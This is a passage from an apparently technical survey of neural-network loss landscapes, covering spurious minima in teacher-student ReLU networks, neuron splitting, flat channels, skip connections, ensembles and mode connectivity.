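Splitting also changes the set of perfect solutions. The first section described a teacher ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) and a student with two neurons, whose perfect solutions were two separate points with a ridge between them. Adding a third neuron with zero weights lets the two neurons swap places without any loss:

1. Shrink w_1 from (1, 0) to zero while growing w_3 from zero to (1, 0).
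2. Shrink w_2 from (0, 1) to zero while growing w_1 to (0, 1).
3. Shrink w_3 to zero while growing w_2 to (1, 0).

The student computes the teacher's function at every point along the path. Şimşek and colleagues prove a general version for smooth activation functions. Suppose zero loss requires at least k neurons, and the zero-loss solution at width k is unique up to reordering the neurons. A network of width k then has k! isolated zero-loss solutions. Adding one neuron connects them all, and in a deep network, adding one neuron to each hidden layer does the same. A later section discusses whether paths also connect separately trained networks.

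The connected set consists of flat pieces. In some pieces a neuron contributes nothing to the output, and in others two or more neurons share the same input weights. There are 12 pieces when k = 2 and m = 3, six of each kind, and 60 when k = 3 and m = 4.

With unlimited data and certain activation functions, this set contains every perfect solution. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 students with ten neurons each to match a teacher with four, and all of them reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 student neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group whose output weights added up to zero, so most could have been removed after training.

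### Counting the inherited critical points

A wider network also inherits critical points from networks too narrow to reach zero loss. A critical point with r neurons gives rise to as many flat pieces in a network of width m as there are ways to divide the m neurons among r groups with no group empty. This number is

G(r, m) = Σ_{i=1}^{r} (−1)^{r−i} C(r, i) i^m

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r.

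For a minimal width of k = 30, adding one neuron gives 496 · 30! pieces of perfect solutions. Each distinct minimum of the 29-neuron network contributes 98,890 · 29! pieces, or about 6.6 times as many. With much more width, the perfect pieces outnumber the inherited non-global ones. The total number of inherited non-global pieces is at most (29/30)^m times the number of perfect ones, provided the narrower networks do not have too many distinct critical points. For m = 300, this bound is about 0.004%.

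The counts are consistent with experiments by Şimşek and colleagues. Student networks with one more neuron than their four-neuron teacher reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 neurons always reached it. But the counts don't measure how often training ends at each kind of point, as the six-neuron example showed. The formulas also exclude ReLU networks, where rescaling a neuron's weights creates additional equivalent points.

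### Extra width destroys convexity around the perfect solutions

Safran and colleagues found that extra width makes the landscape around a perfect solution worse. When the student network has the same width as the teacher, the loss is strongly convex near every perfect solution, so gradient descent from a nearby start converges exponentially. With even one extra neuron, every neighbourhood of a perfect solution contains points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, as long as no student neuron is zero.

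The splitting test explains why. Suppose two student neurons, each ½v_1, together match v_1, and a third matches v_2. If the third neuron shrinks slightly to (1 − ε)v_2, the student's output is too low wherever v_2·x is positive, including at points on the plane v_1·x = 0. Moving the two halves apart therefore lowers the loss to second order, however small ε is, but a student of matched width has no such halves to move.

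The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which guaranteed exponential convergence in the kernel limit, also fails. If we start at the perfect solution and move the two halves apart by ±tu, at right angles to v_1, the loss rises by only 4t³/(3π). The gradient is of order t², so its square is of order t⁴. As t shrinks, the squared gradient becomes arbitrarily small compared with the loss, so no positive μ satisfies the inequality. If t alone changed, gradient flow would shrink t roughly as 1/time and the loss as 1/time³, much slower than exponential decay.

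Training can become easier all the same. These bad directions are exceptional, because the displacements of the neurons that share a teacher neuron have to cancel almost exactly. Safran and colleagues prove this for students with the same number of equal copies of each teacher neuron. Let g_i be the sum of the displacements of the copies of v_i, and let g be the sum of all the g_i. For small displacements at right angles to the neurons, the curvature along the line to the solution is at least

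¼ (|g|² + (1 − 2/π) Σ |g_i|²)

up to a small correction. It is positive unless the displacements nearly cancel for every teacher neuron, which is unlikely in a random direction. They also prove that gradient descent with added noise converges from a nearby start if a similar bound holds without the correction. Their experiments support this for the student's loss, but it remains a conjecture.

Convexity near a solution also affects only runs that reach it. With 20 neurons and matched width, about 94% of runs stop at spurious minima. Splitting turns these minima into saddles, while a perfect solution remains perfect however we split its neurons. This is probably the more important effect, although it does not prove that gradient descent reaches a perfect solution.

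### Flat channels to infinity

The lines of split points are infinitely long because α can be any number when the output weights are trainable. Martinelli and colleagues found that many of these lines have a channel parallel to them, along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along a channel, the input weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

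To see what the two neurons compute, write their input weights as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a unit vector, and their output weights as c/2 + b/(2ε) and c/2 − b/(2ε). With b = c = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, the output weights are 50.5 and −49.5. The large parts of the outputs nearly cancel, and what remains is a difference quotient, the usual approximation to a derivative. As ε goes to zero, the pair computes

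c σ(w·x) + b (Δ·x) σ′(w·x)

The left-hand term is an ordinary neuron. The other is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by the gate σ′(w·x). If σ is the softplus function log(1 + e^z), the gate is the sigmoid. Two softplus neurons with finite weights can approximate this function but not match it exactly.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from standard random weights on synthetic regression problems, using smooth activation functions and thresholds. They counted a run as in a channel if its weights had become very large, two neurons had almost parallel input weights, and more than 90% of the last updates lay along the channel. A substantial share of runs entered channels on every dataset, and the share was higher when the target function was rough. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer.

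The final losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending up in a channel is not necessarily bad. In one example with two neurons, the best possible solution lies at the end of a channel and cannot be reached with finite weights.

A training run in a channel is easy to mistake for one that has reached a flat minimum. The loss differs from its limiting value by an amount proportional to ε², and the output weights grow as 1/ε, so the slope along the channel shrinks as ε³. Under gradient flow, doubling the output weights therefore takes about 15 times as long as reaching their current size did. Even with accurate solvers for gradient flow, Martinelli and colleagues never got 1/ε above a few hundred.

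Ordinary gradient descent stops even earlier, because the curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε² and a step size η becomes unstable once the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. In the two-neuron example, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes, got stuck soon after entering the channel. At that point the weights are finite, the loss has almost stopped falling, and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is close to zero, as at a flat minimum. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

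To test whether the loss kept falling, they repeatedly halved ε and let gradient flow readjust the other weights. The loss fell each time, and b, c, w and Δ seemed to settle at fixed values. Except in the two-neuron example, which they analysed mathematically, this is numerical evidence for a minimum at infinity, not a proof.

ReLU networks can also have channels, at least with unlimited data. With finite data, gradient flow may get stuck at a kink in the loss first. The students with output weights fixed at 1 cannot enter a channel, because their output weights cannot grow in opposite directions. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models such as transformers, but had not yet measured how often these occur.

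## How many extra neurons are enough to remove the spurious minima?

Splitting a neuron turns the old minima into saddles, but a wider student can have spurious minima of its own. To look for them, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of widths up to m = 20, with orthonormal teachers and output weights fixed at 1, as before. With k = 17 teacher neurons, 89.7% of runs stopped at a spurious minimum when the student also had 17, but only 20.9% did when it had one extra. They found none with two or more extra neurons at any size they tested.

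Huang and colleagues repeated the runs with one extra neuron from 10,000 starting points for each size. The table compares the two experiments. "Unsettled" runs were still moving when training stopped. The last two columns are averages over the spurious minima from the 1,000 runs.

| Teacher neurons k (m = k + 1) | Stuck, 1,000 runs | Stuck, 10,000 runs | Unsettled, 10,000 runs | Loss | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue |
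|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.021 | 0.0059 |
| 9 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | | |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.018 | 0.0057 |
| 11 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.017 | 0.0056 |
| 12 | 0.3% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 0.016 | 0.0054 |
| 13 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 4.2% | 0.038 | 0.0015 |
| 14 | 5.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.0020 |
| 15 | 10.1% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.032 | 0.0040 |
| 16 | 18.0% | 28.6% | 6.0% | 0.031 | 0.0055 |
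| 17 | 20.9% | 36.9% | 5.6% | 0.031 | 0.0070 |
| 18 | 36.9% | 42.3% | 5.1% | 0.028 | 0.0064 |
| 19 | 49.1% | 51.5% | 4.3% | 0.027 | 0.0077 |

One extra neuron mostly shifts the problem to larger teacher networks. With one extra neuron and 19 teacher neurons, about half of the runs still fail, roughly as many as at matched width with 11 or 12 teacher neurons.

The two experiments differ much more here than they did at matched width. With 12 teacher neurons, Huang and colleagues report 19 times as many stuck runs as Safran and Shamir. Safran and Shamir counted a run only after verifying that it had ended next to a minimum, whereas Huang and colleagues used thresholds for the loss and the gradient. At all these minima the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is below 0.01, so the landscape is almost flat in some direction, and it is easy to mistake a run that is moving slowly past a saddle for one that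 has stopped. Safran and Shamir's lower figures are therefore probably more accurate, although they come from fewer runs.

### What happens to the symmetric families

In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), Arjevani and Field extended their formulas for symmetric minima to students with one or two extra neurons. As in their earlier work, the input dimension equals the number of teacher neurons (d = k).

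The most symmetric family, in which every student neuron points away from its teacher neuron, disappears with one extra neuron. For large d, the Hessian then has the eigenvalue

1/4 − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075

in d − 1 independent directions, so the critical point is a saddle. The margin is thin. The formula leaves out terms of order 1/√d, which could outweigh 0.0075 in a network of moderate size, so the leading term alone does not settle the sign at, say, d = 20. This matters little for training, because gradient descent from standard random weights does not find this family anyway.

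The family with one reversed neuron, which gradient descent does find, is harder to remove. At matched width, its critical points are minima for d ≥ 6. With one extra neuron they are minima only for d ≥ 8, and with two they are all saddles. Two extra neurons also remove the minima in the family where all neurons but one are reversed.

Safran and Shamir had already found the smallest case. With eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons, one run in 1,000 stopped at this point:

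| Student neuron | Along its own teacher vector | Along v_8 | Along each other teacher vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 to w_7 | 0.9841 | 0.2301 | −0.0298 |
| w_8 | (same as next column) | −0.1890 | 0.1263 |
| w_9 | (none) | −0.4862 | 0.0687 |

Seven neurons nearly match their teacher neurons. The other two point away from v_8, at angles of 119° and 160° to it. These two are 40° apart, whereas splitting a neuron in an old minimum would give two parallel neurons. The minimum is therefore new, with two different neurons in place of the single reversed one.

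By the splitting test from the previous section, splitting any one of the nine neurons turns the minimum into a saddle. For w_9, the average over all directions is slightly positive, but the test is negative in the plane of w_9 and v_8. Adding a tenth neuron can therefore create a direction in which the loss decreases, which agrees with the theorem.

Up to k = 12, the stuck runs with one extra neuron probably all belong to this family. Their average loss falls as k grows, and their smallest eigenvalue declines slowly from 0.0059 to 0.0054. Arjevani and Field calculate a limit of 0.0044 for large d. At k = 13, the loss more than doubles and the smallest eigenvalue drops to 0.0015. From k = 13 on, most stuck runs probably end in other families, which have more reversed neurons and have only just turned from saddles into minima.

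### Why two extra neurons remove the family with one reversed neuron

The extra neurons change the curvature at these critical points but hardly lower the loss. The leading term of the loss is 0.297/d at matched width, 0.2673/d with one extra neuron and 0.2672/d with two. (The paper prints these coefficients ten times too large, as its exact value for the first, 1/2 − 2/π², shows.)

Arjevani and Field proved that two extra neurons are enough using only the block of the Hessian that contains the second derivatives for two of the student's neurons. For large d, this block has an eigenvalue of about −0.12. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than that of such a block, so the full Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue. By symmetry, it has at least d − 2 negative eigenvalues, in directions that treat the matched teacher neurons unequally.

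The way the minimum disappears may also explain why so few runs reach it when there is one extra neuron. Within the subspace where the change happens, the minimum turns directly into a maximum, rather than a saddle, when many saddles close in on it from all sides and pass through it. With an odd number n of interchangeable neurons, the typical number of saddles is 2^(n−1) − 1, which is 63 for the seven matched neurons in the example. As the saddles approach, the region from which gradient descent reaches the minimum shrinks rapidly. With one extra neuron, the smallest eigenvalue in this subspace is 0.023 for large d, compared with 0.091 at matched width, so the saddles are presumably already close. Arjevani and Field offer this as an interpretation of the experiments and have not calculated the size of the region.

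They also warn that as d increases, new families with several reversed neurons appear, and that two extra neurons may not remove these.

### Families of reversed neurons

Huang and colleagues studied those larger families by tracking inner products, which they call overlaps, instead of the weights. The overlaps are w_i·w_j between student neurons and w_i·v_j between student and teacher neurons. A student with 18 neurons and a teacher with 17 have 477 overlaps, however many inputs there are.

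At a spurious minimum, the student neurons fall into two groups, reversed and aligned, and the neurons within a group are alike, so the overlaps take only a few values. This pattern reduces the conditions for a critical point at matched width to 11 equations, which can be solved with Newton's method. Each number of reversed neurons gives one family of solutions, and the calculated losses match the levels at which training runs stop.

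As in the six-neuron minimum, the aligned neurons hold the reversed ones in place by compensating for them. The more neurons are reversed, the more compensation they need, until the arrangement becomes unstable. Huang and colleagues also trained students whose weight vectors had to stay orthonormal, which makes compensation impossible. The distinct loss levels disappeared, but with 17 neurons these students never matched the teacher, and their losses spread between about 0.18 and 0.30.

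A milder variant fixed each weight vector's length at 1 but let its direction vary. Compensation was still possible, and the families returned. But with 19 student neurons and 17 teacher neurons, the lowest loss was about 0.355. The two spare neurons could neither shrink to zero nor share a teacher neuron with another student neuron, so they added irreducible error. Extra neurons therefore help only if training can shrink them.

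For ordinary students, the next table shows where 10,000 random starts ended with 17 teacher neurons:

| Reversed student neurons | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The columns for m = 17 and m = 18 leave out about 4% and 19% of the runs, which probably ended with five or more reversed neurons or had not settled.

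With two extra neurons, 36 of the 10,000 runs ended in families with two or three reversed neurons. At that rate, Safran and Shamir should have seen three or four such runs among their 1,000, and the probability of seeing none is about 3%. The 36 runs may have stopped near very flat saddles, or Safran and Shamir may have seen none by chance. No one has verified any of the 36 endpoints as minima the way Safran and Shamir verified theirs.

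In the same paper's comparison of training methods, only 77.50% of plain gradient descent runs with two extra neurons reached the global minimum, rather than 99.63%. When the output weights were trainable too, the figure was 99.48%. If 22.5% of runs were really stuck, Safran and Shamir would have found about 225 spurious minima at this size instead of none, so the runs that fell short had probably not finished. With extra width, the loss near a perfect solution can fall very slowly, as the previous section explained, so the success rate depends on when training stops and how small a loss counts as zero. The figures for one extra neuron vary much less, from 57.5% to 64.2%.

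### Does one extra neuron remove the single reversed neuron?

No run with an extra neuron ended with exactly one reversed neuron, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of that kind in their equations either. They conclude that a single extra neuron eliminates these minima. Arjevani and Field prove that minima with one missed teacher neuron still exist after one neuron is added, which seems to contradict that conclusion.

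The disagreement is partly about whether to count reversed student neurons or missed teacher neurons. In the example with nine student neurons, the student misses one teacher neuron, v_8, but two student neurons point away from it. If we count reversed student neurons, this minimum belongs in the row for two, and the zeros in the row for one are expected. If we count missed teacher neurons, it is the direct successor of the minimum with one reversed neuron.

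This only partly resolves the disagreement. In Huang and colleagues' equations for students with one extra neuron, each reversed neuron has its own teacher neuron, and one spare neuron has free overlaps. The nine-neuron minimum has this form, with one reversed neuron and a spare that also points the wrong way. A complete search for stable solutions with one reversed neuron should therefore have found its counterpart at k = 17. Since Safran and Shamir proved that the minimum exists at k = 8, and the theorem covers all large enough d, the search probably failed because the equations are hard to solve.

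The conclusion is nearly right about training. When the student had an extra neuron, at most one run in 1,000 reached this family for k up to 11.

### A teacher for which no width is enough

These results left open the possibility that some amount of extra width always removes every spurious minimum. Safran and Shamir had conjectured that this might be provable for students sufficiently wider than their teachers. In October 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that the claim is false for some teachers.

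Their counterexample is the teacher from an earlier section, with two inputs and three unit vectors at 0°, 150° and 240°. The student's output weights are trainable, but only the product of a neuron's output weight and the length of its vector matters. We call this product the neuron's size. At the spurious minimum with three student neurons, the sizes are 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60 and the angles are 320°, 190° and 65°. The third student neuron points almost exactly opposite to the teacher neuron at 240°, with 175° between them. The other two have turned 40° or more away from the nearest teacher neurons to compensate.

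The closed formula for Gaussian inputs gives a loss of about 0.0042 at this point, or 1.7% of the loss of the best constant prediction. The network approximates the teacher well here, but no small change to its weights reduces the loss.

To extend the minimum to wider students, Zimmermann and colleagues split the reversed neuron. With two inputs, there is only one direction at right angles to a neuron, so the splitting test reduces to comparing two sums of sines, one over the other student neurons and one over the teacher neurons. For the reversed neuron, the student sum is 2.11 and the teacher sum is 2.00. The student's output is too high where this neuron switches on, and moving the two copies apart would raise it further, so the split point is still a minimum. For the other two neurons, the teacher sum is larger, and splitting either would give a saddle.

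The same argument works for any number of copies. If the copies have moved slightly apart, merging them into one neuron at their average angle, weighted by size, cannot increase the loss, because near 65° the effect of a neuron on the loss is a convex function of its angle. The merged network has three neurons and lies close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least 0.0042, and so is the wider network's. Even a student with a million neurons has such a minimum, with all the spare neurons at 65°. The minimum is flat because shifting size from one copy to another doesn't change the output.

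Lean has checked the whole proof using exact fractions. The result still holds if the teacher's vectors change slightly, because the minimum with three neurons is strict, apart from the usual rescaling, and the two sums differ by a definite amount.

### Why a linear skip connection helps

A skip connection passes the input directly to the output, past the hidden layer. Zimmermann and colleagues add a trainable linear one, so that the network computes

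f(x) = b·x + a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x)

where b is a vector with one weight for each input. They prove that if the teacher's output weights are positive and its vectors all lie in one plane, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. The student needs no extra neurons for this. Matched width is enough, and the theorem holds for every larger width too. The input can have any number of dimensions.

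The reason lies in the identity that also explained the six-neuron minimum:

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

Reversing a neuron changes only the linear half, and the spurious minimum arises because the other neurons have to repair that half.

With a skip connection, they no longer have to. The linear halves of all the neurons add up to a single linear function of the input, and b can correct it exactly, whatever the neurons do. For example, ReLU(−x_1) + x_1 = ReLU(x_1), so a reversed neuron together with a skip of x_1 is a perfect copy of the teacher neuron. The loss becomes

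L = L_abs + ½|b − b*|²

where L_abs compares only the absolute-value parts of student and teacher, and b* is the skip vector that makes the linear parts agree. At every local minimum b equals b*, because moving b towards b* always lowers the loss.

Some experiments with other activation functions fit this explanation. In runs with 12 student and 12 teacher neurons, Huang and colleagues saw reversed neurons with the leaky ReLU, which also has an absolute-value part. They saw none with the sigmoid-shaped error function. It has no such part, because reversing the vector reverses the sign of its output. They tried only a few starts for the error function, so its result is weak evidence.

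The identity does not complete the proof, because L_abs could have spurious minima of its own. Zimmermann and colleagues rule them out in several steps:

1. At a local minimum, every student neuron with a non-zero output weight lies in the plane of the teacher's vectors. If any output weight is zero, the loss is zero. So a spurious minimum can only have active neurons in that plane.
2. Because only absolute values matter, each neuron acts like a line through the origin instead of an arrow. If two student neurons shared a line, turning them in opposite directions would lower the loss, so the m neurons lie on m different lines.
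3. The effect on the loss of adding a small neuron depends on its angle. Between student lines, this function obeys the equation for a thin elastic ring bent by forces, and every gap between neighbouring student lines must contain a teacher line.
4. There are m gaps and at most k teacher lines, so m cannot be larger than k. This excludes every spurious minimum in a student with extra neurons.
5. At matched width, student and teacher lines must alternate around the circle. In that case one can write down a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

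The last step depends on a complicated trigonometric inequality from an AI-assisted proof search. Zimmermann and colleagues repeatedly tried but failed to turn it into a readable argument, so the complete proof exists only in Lean.

The teacher at 0°, 150° and 240° satisfies the conditions of the theorem. For this teacher, a skip connection with two trainable weights removes spurious minima that would remain even with a million extra neurons. The theorem does not cover students with negative output weights, which standard random initialization would give to about half of the neurons. It also does not cover deep networks, where skip connections are most common, or how fast gradient descent converges.

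For a finite sample, the guarantee is weaker. It covers only points whose loss is the lowest within some fixed distance, and a smaller distance requires the sample to resemble a Gaussian distribution more closely. Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether the empirical loss has narrower spurious minima.

### What remains open for orthonormal teachers

The counterexample shows that a student can have spurious minima however much wider it is than its teacher. But it does not cover the orthonormal teachers this research began with, because three vectors in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another.

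The mechanism behind the counterexample seems to fail for those teachers. It requires a minimum where at least one neuron can be split without creating a saddle, but splitting any neuron created a saddle at every matched-width minimum in the previous section's experiments, and does so at the nine-neuron minimum above. Wider students could still have minima of other kinds. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, in three or more dimensions, the loss is zero at any local minimum where a neuron has an output weight of zero, so every spare neuron at a spurious minimum must contribute to the output.

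No theorem says how many extra neurons are enough for all orthonormal teachers. Two are enough for the family with one reversed neuron, at least when d is large, and they were enough in nearly all runs with up to 20 student neurons. But with one extra neuron, the failure rate rose from 0.1% for 8 teacher neurons to about 50% for 19, and the same rise may occur with two extra neurons for larger teachers. No one knows whether the required number stays fixed or grows with the teacher.

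It is also unknown whether a skip connection would help here. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that their theorem holds for all teachers with positive output weights, including orthonormal ones. Their proof uses the order of lines around a circle, and they know of no replacement for this ordering in higher dimensions.

### Why this does not contradict the mean-field theorem

Chizat and Bach proved that an infinitely wide network reaches a global minimum if its neurons start in all directions and training converges. The counterexample has spurious minima at every finite width. These results are consistent because the theorem describes where training ends from such a start, not which minima exist.

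At the spurious minimum, all the student's neurons point in three directions, none of them near 240°, the direction of the teacher neuron the student has missed. Adding a small neuron at 240° would lower the loss. Every spurious minimum with this kind of loss has a direction in which a small new neuron would lower the loss. This is because the rates at which the loss changes when we add a little of each teacher neuron add up to −2L, where L is the current loss, so at least one of them must be negative.

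A network with neurons in all directions already has some near 240°. Gradient descent makes these grow, so the student never converges to a solution with a reversed neuron in their place. The spare neurons at the spurious minimum cannot grow in that direction because they all point at 65°, and turning any of them slightly does not lower the loss.

A wide student would start close to this minimum only if every neuron started near one of the three directions, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the width. Training could also reach the minimum from further away, since the neurons move together. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with two inputs, a critical point with positive output weights has at most 2k different neuron directions, so for this teacher even a student with a million neurons has to end up with six or fewer. Neither theorem establishes how often gradient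 descent leads a wide but finite student to the wrong directions.

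## Do different random initialisations lead to different solutions?

Two runs of gradient descent from different random weights almost never end at the same point, but the results can differ in three ways. The networks may have different weights and still compute the same function, for example if two neurons are swapped. They may compute different functions that fit the training data equally well, as happens in the kernel limit. Or one may end with a higher training loss than the other, as in the teacher-student problem, where 94% of runs with 20 neurons got stuck above zero loss and the rest reached zero.

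Standard image classifiers reach nearly the same training loss from different random initialisations. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained ten networks of each of 14 designs on CIFAR-10, and the training losses within each design had a standard deviation of less than 10%. Practitioners have tuned these designs until they train reliably, so this result doesn't show that worse minima are absent. For such networks, the open question is whether separate runs find the same function.

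### Disagreement on new data

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared convolutional networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. The weight vectors of any two runs were almost at right angles to each other. This shows only that the weights differ, because reordering a network's hidden units also moves its weights far from the original without changing the function it computes. So they also counted how often two networks gave the same test image different labels. Snapshots from a single run mostly agreed, while the final networks of separate runs disagreed much more.

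In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) report that two runs of a larger network, ResNet-164, disagreed on 19.97% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Each run classified about 78.5% of the test images correctly. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on 38% of the images, according to a formula derived by Fort and colleagues. The two runs therefore share many mistakes but clearly compute different functions. Networks of this type misclassify fewer than 0.1% of their training images, so nearly all of the disagreement is on images outside the training set.

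The difference between separate runs and snapshots of one run is even larger when the inputs are unfamiliar. Fort and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured the spread of the predicted probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the predictions agree. It was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for snapshots of one run. Adding random changes to the weights of a trained network gave at most 0.155, so networks near one solution disagreed much less than networks trained from different initialisations.

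A random seed normally sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. When Fort and colleagues varied them separately, the starting weights had the larger effect, but the order of the data also changed the predictions, especially at high learning rates. On GPUs, even two runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with slightly different predictions, presumably because of rounding differences.

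### Why averaging the predictions helps

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. For the squared error, an exact identity shows what this gains. If f_1, …, f_M are the predictions for an input with label y, and f̄ is their average, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_j − y)² − average of (f_j − f̄)²

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. With a label of 1 and predictions of 0.7 and 1.1, the members' squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. The variance is 0.04, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.01. Copies of one network that differ only in the order of their hidden units make identical predictions, so averaging them would not reduce the error.

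Classification error doesn't follow this identity exactly, but it falls in a similar way as networks are added. Garipov and colleagues measured a test error for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 of 21.5% with one network, 19.0% with an ensemble of two and 18.6% with three. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that five is a common choice and that larger ensembles bring diminishing returns.

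That survey also repeats the common explanation that separate runs end in distinct regions with high-loss barriers between them. The runs do differ in their predictions, but the barriers appear only along the straight line between their solutions.

### Curved paths of low loss

In the earlier example with the loss (1 − vw)², the loss rises on the straight line between two perfect solutions but stays at zero along the curve vw = 1. In 2018, two groups independently found similar curves between large trained networks. The method of Garipov and colleagues trains the path itself:

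1. Train two networks from different random starts, with final weights w_A and w_B.
2. Introduce a third weight vector θ and define the curve (1 − t)² w_A + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w_B, which runs from w_A at t = 0 to w_B at t = 1. Initially θ is the midpoint between the two networks.
3. Pick a random t, compute the loss of the network at that point of the curve, and take a gradient step on θ to lower it.
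4. Repeat until the average loss along the curve stops falling.

The table shows the training losses, which include a small penalty on large weights. The second column is for the worse of the two trained networks.

| Network and dataset | Trained networks | Peak on the straight line | Peak on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
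| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of the convolutional networks at the peak of the straight line are worse than guessing. The loss is almost constant along the curves. The same pattern appears for a recurrent network that predicts the next word. The trained networks had a perplexity of 83 on held-out text (roughly, the number of words over which the prediction is spread). Perplexity rose to 682 on the straight line but only to 89 on the curve.

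Draxler and colleagues used a method from chemistry that treats the path between two trained networks as an elastic band. It starts with a chain of networks along the straight line, moves each one downhill at right angles to the chain, and inserts new ones where the loss between neighbours is still high. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss was 0.016 at the trained networks and 0.032 at the highest point of the path. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it rose more, from 0.043 to 0.298, though an untrained network has a loss of 4.6. A better search might find a path with a lower peak, so these peak values are upper bounds.

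They concluded that barriers shrink as networks get wider and especially deeper. Their results support the effect of depth more clearly. For networks with one convolutional layer, increasing the width from 12 to 96 channels reduced the rise in training loss from 0.095 to 0.058 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.29 to 0.28 on CIFAR-100. Increasing the depth from one to three convolutional layers of 48 channels reduced the rise from 0.30 to 0.17 on CIFAR-100.

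### Are the minima isolated?

Trained networks are better thought of as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate bowls. If they were isolated minima, the loss would have to rise along every path away from them, but it stays flat along these curves. This agrees with the earlier argument that the perfect solutions of a network with more weights than training examples usually form a surface.

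The endpoints are not exact minima. Along the VGG-16 curve on CIFAR-10, the lowest training loss was 0.028, below the roughly 0.040 at both ends, so training had stopped before reaching the bottom. The curves also join only solutions that training finds, so they are not evidence about spurious minima that it never reaches.

The connected region contains many different functions with nearly the same training loss. Garipov and colleagues formed ensembles from one endpoint of a curve and a second network further along it. The ensemble's test error began to fall once the second network was about a tenth of the way along, and from about four tenths of the way it was as low as for an ensemble of the two endpoints. In most of these networks, rescaling weights or moving neurons could also produce a flat path, but the predictions would stay the same along it and the ensemble would not improve.

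### When a straight line is enough

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked when two training runs end close enough together that error stays low even along the straight line between them. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and random image distortions. They defined the barrier as the highest error along the line between the trained copies minus the average error of the two copies. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

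With k = 0, the copies have identical starting weights. Only a small network for handwritten digits passed the test in this case. For all the larger networks, both training and test error rose to the level of random guessing along the line between the trained copies. So sharing a random start is not enough to make two runs end in the same linearly connected region.

A short period of shared training makes copies of a network linearly connected. Copies of VGG-16 became connected if they split after 1.5% of training, and copies of ResNet-20 if they split after 3%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 needed 20% and Inception-v3 needed 16%, judged by test error. Judged by training error, ResNet-50 needed longer, and copies of Inception-v3 did not become connected at any split point tested.

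Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave some copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full training run after the split, with the learning rate reset. The barriers were the same, so the result comes from the early shared steps.

### Reordering the neurons

Independently trained networks differ in both their initialisation and their early training, but part of the barrier between them could come from the order of their neurons. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that if networks are wide enough, one can reorder the neurons of most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them.

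They could not search all the orderings, so they tested the idea indirectly by comparing the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier changed with width, depth and dataset in very similar ways. This suggests the idea is right, but the evidence is weaker for deep networks. Both barriers were close to the maximum there, the error of random guessing, and barriers with very different causes would look alike at that level.

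Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found suitable orderings directly. Even a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 orderings, and finding the best one for all layers at once is NP-hard. Their fastest method therefore improves one layer at a time. It keeps network A fixed and reorders network B:

1. Choose a hidden layer. For each neuron of A and each neuron of B in that layer, compute a score: the inner product of their incoming weights plus the inner product of their outgoing weights.
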